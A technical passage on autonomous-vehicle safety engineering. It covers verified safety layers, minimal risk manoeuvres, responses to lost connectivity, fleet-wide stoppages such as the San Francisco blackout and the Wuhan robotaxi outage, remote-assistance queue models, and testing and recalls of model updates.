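An earlier design called Perception Simplex applies this idea to missed obstacles. Its verified part groups neighbouring lidar points into objects without any learned model. Under stated conditions, it is certain to detect an object of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the settings. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 metres, it would detect an object 0.7 metres high from 30 metres away, but one 0.4 metres high only from 15 metres. To be sure of stopping for the lower object, the car could drive at no more than about 37 km/h. The verified part has no lane information, so it also makes the car stop for harmless objects in the next lane.

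### Letting the safety layer use the model's output

In *Synergistic Simplex* (May 2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues reduce these unnecessary stops by giving the verified safety layer the lane boundaries that the learned model detects. They write that certification standards prohibit using unverified outputs this way, because an error in the model could then disable the layer meant to catch it. For example, a misplaced lane boundary could make a pedestrian in the car's path appear to be in the next lane.

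Bansal and colleagues draw the driving software as a graph to decide which outputs the safety layer may use. The graph's arrows show which functions depend on which others, and it must not contain loops.

| Relation to the learned obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: no path of arrows in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | Shared preprocessing | No, because one fault could affect both the detector and the safety layer |
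| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Planner | Excluded, because the link would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

Under these conditions, they prove that a fault in the obstacle detector alone still can't cause unsafe behaviour. Protection gets weaker if lane detection fails at the same time. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe behaviour by itself, f₂ the same for an obstacle-detection fault, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of unsafe behaviour is:

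- f₁ if the safety layer ignores lane information
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ if it uses lane information
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ if there is no safety layer

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for f₁, f₂ and f₃, these probabilities are 20%, 56% and 92%. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because a car that can't detect its lane is dangerous anyway. They compare lane detection to the brakes, which earlier Simplex designs also assume will work.

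This argument is reasonable, but functions that are independent in the graph can still fail together. In the experiments, one end-to-end network produced both lane and obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar inputs. Low sun on a wet road could spoil both outputs at once. The proof's guarantee doesn't cover this kind of double fault, so a team needs to measure how often it happens.

The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator in clear daylight without traffic, and made the learned driver ignore a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver alone crashed in all ten runs, while the cars with a safety layer always stopped in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, the older Perception Simplex completed one run in ten and the new design completed seven, mostly because it released the accelerator instead of braking hard. The new design therefore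 completed more trips than Perception Simplex, with no change in the number of collisions. The learned driver alone completed all ten runs with the obstacle in the next lane without a collision.

Information can also flow from the safety layer to the planner. When the safety layer rejects a plan, it can send the planner the obstacle's location and accept a new plan that passes the same check. In a second simulator, cars completed 29 of 39 runs with this method. Bansal and colleagues contrast this with the first simulator, where no car got past the obstacle in its lane. But the second simulator used different driving software, so the comparison doesn't show how much the method contributed. Sending information in both directions has not yet been tested in one system.

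The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover the example pedestrian, who is walking into the lane. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) illustrates how much such assumptions matter. Its method, which corrects perception errors during a drive, made 33 of 45 otherwise unsafe simulated runs safe. In the other 12, the errors did not fit the error model the method had built from data.

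### From slower driving to a full stop

A car in trouble has several options between normal driving and a full stop. Each step toward a full stop generally needs less sensing and computing.

| Step | What the car does | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives more slowly with larger gaps | All main functions, though some may have a shorter range |
| 2 | Avoids difficult manoeuvres and fast roads | Main perception and planning, and a stored map |
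| 3 | Creeps along using simple obstacle detection | Lidar, a small backup computer, localization, steering and brakes |
| 4 | Leaves the lane and stops on the shoulder or in a bay | Sensing ahead, to the side and behind, path planning, steering and brakes |
| 5 | Stops within its lane | Forward sensing, lane position, steering and brakes |
| 6 | Brakes in a straight line | Brakes and their power supply |

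Slowing to 30 km/h cuts the car's stopping distance from 28.7 metres to 13.4. Aslam and colleagues' system follows part of the fallback sequence. It first drops the perception model that disagrees with the others. If it detects an unknown object, it switches to lidar clustering, which recognises vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as cylinders. Its last resort is an emergency stop.

Steps 4 to 6 are minimal risk manoeuvres, which bring the car to a minimal risk condition. ISO (2024) sets minimum requirements for them in its standard 23793-1, where BSI counts five types. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *ISO 23793-1:2024* (2024), the standard contains test procedures only for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the stop within the lane. It doesn't cover how the car detects the trouble that triggers a manoeuvre.

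Leaving the lane usually lets the car stop in a better place but takes longer. If the next bay is 150 metres away, a car at 30 km/h needs 18 seconds to reach it. Stopping within the lane from 50 km/h takes less than 5 seconds at 3 m/s². The backup computer, sensors and power supply must keep working throughout the manoeuvre. The car should therefore move down the ladder early. If it waits until its main computer fails, it may be able to do only the last step.

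In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) propose a dedicated system for the fallback software, whereas they quote the ISO standard as making it part of the automated driving system. A separate computer seems better, at least for stopping within the lane, because otherwise one software crash could disable both normal driving and the fallback.

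### When stopping is dangerous

A minimal risk condition is the least risky state an automated car can reach at a given moment, though that state may still be too dangerous. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 possible triggers for stopping in such a state, from flash ice to a lost radio link. They conclude that what the car should do next depends on both why and where it stopped.

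In a live lane, the main danger is being hit from behind. Suppose a driver follows the example car at 50 km/h with a gap of one second, or 13.9 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver then brakes equally hard, the driver hits it at about 33 km/h. If the car brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver can stop in time, but the car then needs 48 metres to stop and has to verify that this stretch is clear. Brettin and colleagues cite their own earlier simulation of an urban road, which also found that braking in a straight line was an unsafe response to a lost link.

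Other vehicles can still hit the car after it stops. Kröger and Brettin consider a stop in a motorway lane generally unsafe, and a stop on a city street less critical because speeds are lower and drivers are more used to stopped cars. On a motorway, driving slowly to the shoulder may be safer, unless the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane.

Stopping on a level crossing is worse than almost any other choice, because a train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs more than 550 metres to stop. Suppose a monitor triggers a stop when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 15 metres from the first rail. If the brakes take 0.27 seconds to respond and then slow the car at 6 m/s², the front of the car ends up about 5 metres past that rail. The car should instead brake harder or keep going until it is clear of the tracks. At 15 km/h, it can clear a typical crossing, a distance of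 roughly 15 metres, in about four seconds. The fallback system therefore needs a stored map of places where it must not stop, and enough steering and forward sensing to get past them. The car also shouldn't enter a crossing unless there is room for it on the far side.

A self-driving car that pulls over can still block a fire engine. A street 6.5 metres wide with a row of parked cars has about 4.5 metres free. If a car two metres wide stops close to the opposite kerb, it leaves 2.5 metres, which is too narrow for a typical fire engine. On such a street, the car has to continue to a wider place or be able to move again after stopping. According to Kröger and Brettin, the ISO standard requires human interaction before a car resumes driving. If the link is down and the car is empty, somebody has to walk up to it. Emergency crews therefore need a quick way to release the brakes or move the car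 by hand.

The total risk depends on how often cars stop, how dangerous each place is and how long they stay there. If 3,000 cars each make one false stop per 1,000 hours and each stop lasts 20 minutes, on average one of them is blocking something at any time. With the 1,380 false triggers an hour from the earlier example, the average would be 46 cars even if each stop lasted only two minutes. Kröger and Brettin also suggest keeping a car off roads where its fallback manoeuvre would not end in an acceptable place, even if it can drive there normally.

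### What the car must do without its link

A lost link should rarely cause an immediate stop. In the two-state model of the 5G connection, the car receives nothing for half a second or more about 30 times an hour. It can respond in stages:

1. After half a second, it drops shared data that has expired and slows to a speed that suits its own sensors.
2. After several seconds, it avoids starting manoeuvres that may need remote assistance, such as entering a narrow construction site.
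3. If the link stays down for minutes, it finishes the trip or drives to a suitable stopping place from its stored map.

Throughout these stages, the car keeps performing all the driving functions the team assigned to its own computer. After stopping, it should keep its hazard lights on, let passengers out and detect approaching emergency vehicles. These functions also need power and software that don't depend on the network.

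Remote driving is more difficult, because people may use it where the car's own software can't cope. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a remote driver steering a car through a construction site that is outside the car's design domain. If the link fails, the remote driver can't control the car, and its software may be unable to stop it safely. They propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre on its own. They also quote British guidance that requires on-board self-driving ability for this purpose.

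One way to prepare for a lost link is to keep a clear corridor ahead of the car that is long enough to stop in. At 20 km/h, a car that takes half a second to detect the loss and then brakes at 2 m/s² needs 10.5 metres. The corridor protects people ahead of the car but not a driver behind it, and it works only if nobody steps into it after the link fails.

The team can test these responses in simulation by cutting the link and triggering each step of the ladder every ten metres along the route. A 5 km route has 500 test points, which makes 3,000 runs for the six steps. If a run ends with the car on a level crossing, in front of a fire station or in a fast lane, the team should change the response at that point or remove the road from the car's design domain.

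## Failures that stop many vehicles at once

One car that loses its connection and parks in a bay causes little trouble, but hundreds of cars stopping within the same few minutes can trap passengers and block ambulances, even if each has followed its fallback rules correctly. Tests on single cars don't show this, so the team also has to work out what could stop many cars at once.

### Why reliable cars can fail together

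If each of 3,000 cars breaks down independently about once every 10,000 hours, one car in the fleet stops about every 3 hours and 20 minutes. If a crew takes an hour to clear each car, the chance that ten cars are stopped at any given moment is about 10⁻¹², and the whole fleet would practically never stop at once.

Now suppose 1% of each car's breakdowns come from a single cause that affects every car, such as a fault in the cloud service. In the simplest model of common-cause failure, engineers call this share β and multiply it by the car's total failure rate λ:

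βλ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

This cause stops the whole fleet about once every million hours, or 114 years. A fleet with twenty such causes would stop about every six years.

Ordinary reliability statistics hardly reveal the problem, because the shared cause adds only 0.003 to the fleet's 0.3 breakdowns an hour. Years of records may not contain a single shared failure. The team therefore can't measure β directly and has to start by listing everything the cars share, including software, maps, cloud servers, the mobile operator, remote staff and the digital certificates that prove a car's identity to the server. An expired certificate could disconnect every car in the same second. For each item, the team should write down how many cars would stop, and where, if it failed.

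Many cars can also stop when none of them has broken down, as the San Francisco blackout showed.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they may go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the fleet passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the cars could usually handle them. From about 5 pm, however, requests came in faster than the assistants could answer.

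Waymo described a backlog of requests, which implies that many cars still had a working connection. Lost mobile connections could also have left cars waiting.

The city gave its own account on 13 February in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The timeline combines both filings.

| Time | Event |
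|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo sees no notable problems for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
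| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and one is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. Some stops had causes other than dark traffic signals, such as ordinary congestion. In more than 96% of all the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars.

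Some reports wrongly give the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, mentions over 1,500 stalled ones. Only 829 cars were in the area, so they averaged almost two stops each. The number of different cars that stopped is not public.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it counts a three-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 9 January, Waymo gave no totals and admitted only a "small number of instances" of obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo released the totals three weeks later.

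The city's figures are probably too low because staff had little time to record what the cars did. The city still recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of them blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The emergency line took about 40% more calls than on an average day, mostly unrelated to driverless cars. Its dispatchers also called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency crews moved by hand, while the city documented at least four.

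Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The cars did behave as designed, but the design included the rule that made them wait for confirmation, which was safe only if somebody answered quickly. Waymo says it introduced the rule during its early deployment and is now adapting it to a larger fleet.

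Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that in a regional outage, cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but would not say how many people it had added. It did not commit to feeding the fire department's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software.

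Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. The city disagrees and wants companies to take part in exercises, share data about stopped cars and have emergency plans that grow with their fleets. The city's filing also shows that the hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting effective help, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

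### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months after the San Francisco blackout, driverless taxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, and the local fleet had more than 1,000 cars, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters reported that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, while 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) gives a range of 80 to 100.

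Some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing, according to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into traffic. Gioino (2026) reported in *萝卜快跑”大规模故障后,自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放* that the longest wait was two hours. Police recorded no injuries, although Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that other vehicles rear-ended stopped cars.

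Passengers had different experiences with the emergency button. One pressed it several times, but the system cut off each call, and the passenger had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another reached a person within seconds, who said there was a network fault, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). That passenger's screen showed that staff would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten.

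Police said the preliminary cause was a "system failure". Chinese media attribute the failure to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. This explanation fits the passenger's account and the number of cars that stopped together, but it doesn't explain why only about a tenth of the local fleet was affected. The fault may have hit only some servers, or many of the other cars may have been parked.

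Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its findings. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes by 5 September, according to FintecDaily, and no official finding seems to have appeared since. Other operators therefore can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

An industry insider defended the stop as an active safety measure. That would be reasonable if the cars' own sensors or computers had failed. But if the cars had lost only their cloud link, they should still have been able to leave the fast lane and find a safer place, as a draft Chinese standard would require.

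After the Baidu outage, China stopped issuing new licences for cars that drive without human supervision, so companies could not expand their fleets, enter new cities or start new tests. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) names Pony AI and WeRide among the competitors affected. The authorities were issuing permits again by 23 July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go returned to three Wuhan districts around the start of August. In early September it still avoided the busy centre, and customers in one outer district could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car.

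### How a queue of requests grows

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars ask for help, so the request rates below are assumptions. If each of its 3,000 cars asks once an hour and each request takes an assistant a minute, an average of 50 of its roughly 70 assistants are busy (3,000/60). If the requests are independent, all 70 are busy less than 1% of the time, and nearly every car gets help immediately.

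A blackout makes many cars ask at once. Suppose the 829 cars in the affected area ask six times an hour while the other 2,171 continue to ask once:

(829 × 6 + 2,171 × 1)/60 ≈ 119 requests a minute

Answering these 119 requests a minute would take 119 assistants. With 70 assistants answering 70 requests a minute, the backlog initially grows by 49 a minute. Growth then slows because waiting cars make no new requests. After five minutes, roughly 200 cars are waiting.

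The queue stops growing when cars join it as fast as assistants answer. If an affected car drives for ten minutes between an answer and its next request, and an unaffected car for an hour, the response time R in minutes satisfies

829/(10 + R) + 2,171/(60 + R) = 70

The solution is about 11 minutes. By then, about 770 cars are waiting or receiving help, and about 340 of them are outside the blackout. A single queue for the whole fleet would therefore spread the delays to cities where every signal works.

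These assumptions are too pessimistic for the actual event. They would produce about 2,400 waits an hour in the blackout area, whereas Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 long stops there in eleven hours. The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and Waymo says exchanges with an assistant typically last only seconds. Still, if each answer takes a minute, the pool has no spare capacity once the affected cars each ask about 2.4 times an hour.

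The same model gives a rough comparison of possible remedies.

| Change | Time until a car in the blackout has its answer |
|---|---|
| None | 11 minutes |
| Reserve 40 of the 70 assistants for other cities | 18 minutes, but about 1 minute elsewhere |
| Bring in 30 more assistants | 3 minutes |
| Park half of the cars in the blackout | 2 minutes |
| Let cars settle four out of five additional requests themselves | About 1 minute |

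Reducing the number of requests works best here because it keeps the load at 64, below the 70 assistants available. It also keeps working as the fleet grows. If 5,000 cars in one city each made six requests an hour, they would need 500 assistants.

Real queues can perform worse than this model. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create delays that keep growing. For example, if a car sends a new request every two minutes and the old ones stay in the queue, it will have five or six copies waiting after eleven minutes. Smith also noticed that some of the stopped cars blocked one another. Even with help, the last car in such a line cannot move until the one at the front does.

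### What remote assistants can do

The model treats all assistants as interchangeable, but Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that each request goes to someone certified for that kind of task. Only a team in the United States handles collisions and works with emergency crews. The 70 people on duty include this team, so fewer than 70 may be available for questions about dark signals.

Waymo has four assistance centres and moves work to the others if one fails. If the centres were equally large, losing one would leave about 52 assistants, of whom an average of 50 would be busy at the assumed request rate. Almost any additional demand would then create a queue.

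Seven companies described their systems to Senator Edward J. Markey. The table combines their letters, including the one from the truck developer Aurora (2026), with the delays listed in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | One-way delay | What assistants may do | What the vehicle does if the link or the answer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Advise | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
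| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Approve or suggest a driving choice | Not described |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | Moves to a safe position and stops |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Give limited advice | Comes to a safe state |
| Tesla | Not given | Advise, or drive at up to 16 km/h as a last resort | Not described |
| Waymo | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Advise | Looks for a place to pull over |
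| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Advise | Can pull over by itself |

The senator's office treats latency as a major risk and criticises the lack of a federal limit. Tenths of a second matter when someone is driving remotely, but staffing probably matters more than latency for remote assistance, because the 100 ms difference between Waymo's centres is tiny compared with a wait of several minutes. The office's more important finding is that none of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how large an emergency the staff could handle.

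Waymo's rule for a lost link would not necessarily have helped in San Francisco, because cars with a working connection were waiting, some of them at intersections, for answers that came too late. Aurora's broader rule covers an assistant who fails to respond for any reason. The example car needs the same rule, with a deadline for human answers as well as for the edge server's. If no answer arrives within, say, 20 seconds, the car should choose a manoeuvre that it can confirm is safe using its own sensors, such as turning right and parking.

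Assistants' view of the scene also limits their advice. Zoox gives them the car's visual and audio data and its planned actions. Motional gives them data from the outside cameras and sensors but no view of the cabin. Assistants with a good view can still be wrong. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

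The senator's office asks whether high latency contributed to that error. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, but the assistant was in Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation. The case shows that advice can make a car less safe. When an assistant's answer contradicts what the sensors detect, the car should keep to the more cautious interpretation or ask a second person. Those additional questions use staff time, so the queue calculation should include them.

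Better driving software can reduce the demand for remote help. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. These are shares, so they don't show how far the total number of requests fell.

### Letting cars decide without asking

Waymo's new blackout message makes it safer for a car to proceed without asking a person. Suppose one signal in 1,000 is normally dark, and the car's software recognises every dark signal but misclassifies one lit signal in 1,000 as dark. About half of the signals it classes as dark are actually lit, so it makes sense for the car to ask a person. If nine out of ten signals in a district are dark during a blackout, only about one in 9,000 of those it classes as dark is lit. The car can then treat the junction as a four-way stop without waiting for confirmation.

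A message telling cars that a district has lost power could cause errors in many of them at once. If somebody marks the wrong district, any car there that mistakes a lit signal for a dark one will trust the mistake. Each message should cover a limited area, expire after a set time, and never override a light that the car can see. It also needs to reach the fleet before the mobile network fails. A car that has lost its link can instead use a stored rule, such as treating several dark signals in a row as a sign of a local power cut.

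### Withdrawing early and adding staff

In San Francisco, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. In the queue model, most of the backlog builds up in the first half hour, so an operator that waits for complaints will usually act too late. The system should automatically stop accepting new rides in the affected area, for instance when the load stays above the capacity of 60 assistants for three minutes.

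A false alarm would do relatively little harm. Waymo's 3,000 cars provide about 400,000 rides a week, or 19 per car per day. If they work 20 hours a day, suspending 829 cars for an hour would prevent roughly 800 rides. The harm would be greater in an evacuation, when people without their own cars may depend on the service.

Suspending rides doesn't clear the streets immediately. The city received most of its reports in the two hours after Waymo's suspension, when cars still had to park or return through the same dark junctions. Depots may also have lost power, as some of Waymo's facilities did. It is better to use each car's stored map to send it to the nearest legal parking space that leaves room for emergency vehicles, then return the cars to their depots later in small groups.

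Zoox already monitors how busy its assistants are and can reduce the number of available cars, call in more people or transfer work to another centre. Training takes about 60 days at Motional, so extra staff called in during a surge have to qualify in advance and practise regularly.

Assistants should also sort requests by consequence. A car blocking an ambulance comes first, then cars blocking other traffic, then cars with passengers in exposed places. A car stopped safely in a parking bay can wait longer. If a car's software resolves the problem, the request should disappear from the queue.

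The hotline for emergency crews needs its own staff, because their calls increase at the same time as requests from cars. From July 2026, California limits the wait to reach a person to 30 seconds, but a quick answer isn't enough if that person can't move the car. The number of retrieval crews also limits how quickly stopped cars can be cleared. If 100 cars stop and 20 crews need half an hour for each, the last passenger waits two and a half hours. Firefighters can help in urgent cases if they have a quick way to move a car, but San Francisco's officials don't want their crews to become the operator's default roadside service.

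### Separating the cloud systems

If one group of cloud servers supports all 1,000 cars in a city, a fault in that group can affect every car. Dividing the fleet equally among four separate server regions limits a fault in one region to 250 cars. The other three regions need spare capacity to take over its work. If all four normally run at 80% of capacity, the remaining three would have to run at 107% and could fail too. They can absorb the work only if each normally runs below 75%.

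Cars that reconnect at the same time can also overload a server that has just recovered. If 1,000 cars each try once a second, the server receives 1,000 requests a second. If each car instead tries once at a random moment in the next minute, the average falls to about 17 requests a second.

Separate regions can still fail together if they all depend on the same login service, mobile operator or faulty configuration file. The team should therefore trace each region's dependencies to find any that the regions share.

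### Practising the emergency

Written plans will miss some shared dependencies, so the operator can start with a tabletop exercise in which its staff, the fire department and the emergency dispatchers work through a blackout minute by minute. San Francisco asks for such exercises and, where needed, tests on the road. SFCTA is also preparing joint communication procedures and emergency plans with a neighbouring county, using a federal grant.

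A second exercise can load the real assistance centres with simulated requests while a separate team handles the live fleet. It should begin without warning at a busy hour, since volunteers who expect a drill will answer faster. The operator can then cut the cloud link to 50 cars on a closed site, with a person in each, and later also block the cars' way to the parking spaces.

During the exercise, the operator should measure the longest time any car stays stopped in a traffic lane, the longest wait on the emergency line and the time until the fleet stops taking new passengers. The operator should set a limit for each beforehand and repeat the exercise whenever the fleet grows substantially, because a staff of 70 that can handle 800 cars in a blackout may fail with 1,600.

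## Updating and retraining models across a fleet

An operator has to repeat its emergency exercises when the fleet grows, and most of its other tests whenever the software changes. Waymo's school-bus defect came from a software change. According to NHTSA, the cars already had features to keep them from holding up buses and emergency vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on too early.

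### From recordings to a new version

A new model typically goes through these steps:

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Collect recordings from the fleet | Situations that led to hard braking, an alarm or a request for help | Errors that triggered nothing |
| Retrain the model | Whether it can learn the new cases | Whether it still handles the old ones |
| Compare it with the old version on recordings and in simulation | New and repaired errors in known situations | Situations missing from the collection |
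| Run it silently in cars | Disagreements with the old version on today's roads | What follows from the new version's own decisions |
| Release it to a few cars | How it drives and how other people react | Rare events, other cities and other seasons |
| Release it more widely | Rarer events, and the load on servers and staff | Problems too rare even for the whole fleet |
| Withdraw it if necessary | Whether the problem disappears with the version | Why the problem arose |

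One camera stream of 25 Mbit/s produces 225 GB in a 20-hour day, or 675 TB a day for 3,000 cars, so cars upload only selected clips. If a detector misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the car doesn't brake and no alarm goes off, so the team should also upload some clips chosen at random. People or a larger model then have to label the clips, because a new model would learn the old model's mistakes if it were trained on the old model's labels.

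In silent running, known as shadow mode, the new version receives live sensor data and plans its own actions, but the old version drives. If the two plan clearly different actions once every 100 km, 3,000 cars each driving 300 km a day would log 9,000 disagreements a day, which is too many for people to review. Thirty cars would log 90 a day. The team can start by reviewing cases where one version would have stopped and the other would have driven on.

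Shadow mode can miss that a new version brakes too late. The old version brakes in time, the danger passes, and the log doesn't record what the new version would have done a second later. Running both versions also takes spare computing capacity, and the extra heat can slow down the version that is driving. Replaying recordings in a data centre avoids this extra load on the car, but it doesn't test timing on the car's own computer.

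### A better average with new errors

Suppose a team tests both versions on 10,000 recorded encounters:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,350 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 250 | 250 |

The new version lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, but it fails in 150 encounters that the old one handled, which the overall rate doesn't show. The team therefore needs to count new and repaired errors separately, as in the test of a compressed model. If 40 of the 150 new errors involve pedestrians at night, the team should probably reject the version despite its lower error rate.

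Some new errors arise by chance, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Two models trained on the same data therefore make somewhat different mistakes. The team can measure this effect by training the old design twice on the old data and comparing the results. Starting from the old model's weights, or penalising changes to answers that were right, usually reduces new errors, though it can also reduce the average improvement. New errors that arise by chance are as dangerous on the road as any others, so they still count against the release.

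Testing the changed model alone isn't enough either. Waymo's new predictions could have been more accurate overall and still have triggered the old rule about blocking buses, though NHTSA's report doesn't say whether they were. Comparing the two versions' complete driving plans could have revealed the problem, because the new version would have planned to move off while the old one waited. The team should keep every such scene in a permanent test set and test each later version on it.

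### How large a trial release has to be

Suppose the team wants 95% confidence that a dangerous event happens no more often than once in 100,000 km. If events are independent and have a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so the trial needs about 300,000 km without an event.

At 300 km a day per car, 30 cars take 33 days to drive 300,000 km, and 3,000 cars take 8 hours. If the true rate is one event per 100,000 km, both trials produce three events on average, but the larger trial produces more while staff recognise the problem and stop the cars. If that takes a day, the 30 cars drive another 9,000 km and have an average of 0.09 further events, while the 3,000 cars drive another 900,000 km and have an average of nine. The slower trial also covers several weeks of weather and traffic, whereas eight hours might not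 include any school-run traffic.

The test is strict, because even a version with an event rate of one per 300,000 km, a third of the limit, would fail it 63% of the time. A team that accepts a few events needs a longer trial to reach the same confidence.

Even 300,000 km is far too little driving to reveal rarer problems. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the school-bus defect between 25 September and 14 November 2025. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time, so there was roughly one citation per 1.9 million km. A trial of 300,000 km would have had about a 15% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, 30 cars would have needed to drive for about 21 months. The defect was more common than the citations, since the first known event, on 22 September, didn't lead to one. Waymo found that event by monitoring its cars, which is a good reason not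 to rely on police reports.

The team can stage or simulate rare situations instead of waiting for them. A few hundred such encounters with school buses, with different lights, lanes and children, would test the changed behaviour more thoroughly than months of ordinary driving. This works only for situations the team thinks of.

### Recalls of models and of ordinary software

In the United States, a recall is a formal response to a safety defect, and a software recall may not require a workshop visit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes the first of Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls, which concerned a tendency to hit gates and chains. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) covers the latest two. For comparison, the table includes a faulty update to an ordinary car, from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall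 Report 25V710* (2025).

| Recall | Vehicles | What went wrong | Was a learned model at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars detected barriers badly or responded badly to them | Possibly |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New predictions triggered an old rule | Probably, together with the rule |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Cars detected water but drove on | Probably not in detection, possibly in planning |
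| Freeway construction, July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars missed the construction zone or gave other hazards priority | Probably in part |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | Probably in part |
| Officers directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | A car crashed after something briefly hid the officer directing it | Unclear |
| Jeep Wrangler 4xe, October 2025 | 24,238 | Two on-board computers failed to communicate properly | No |

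The answers in the last column are partly inferred, because Waymo doesn't say in its filings which functions use learned models. But all six Waymo cases look like performance gaps, since none of the descriptions mentions a broken part. The Jeep case was a software fault.

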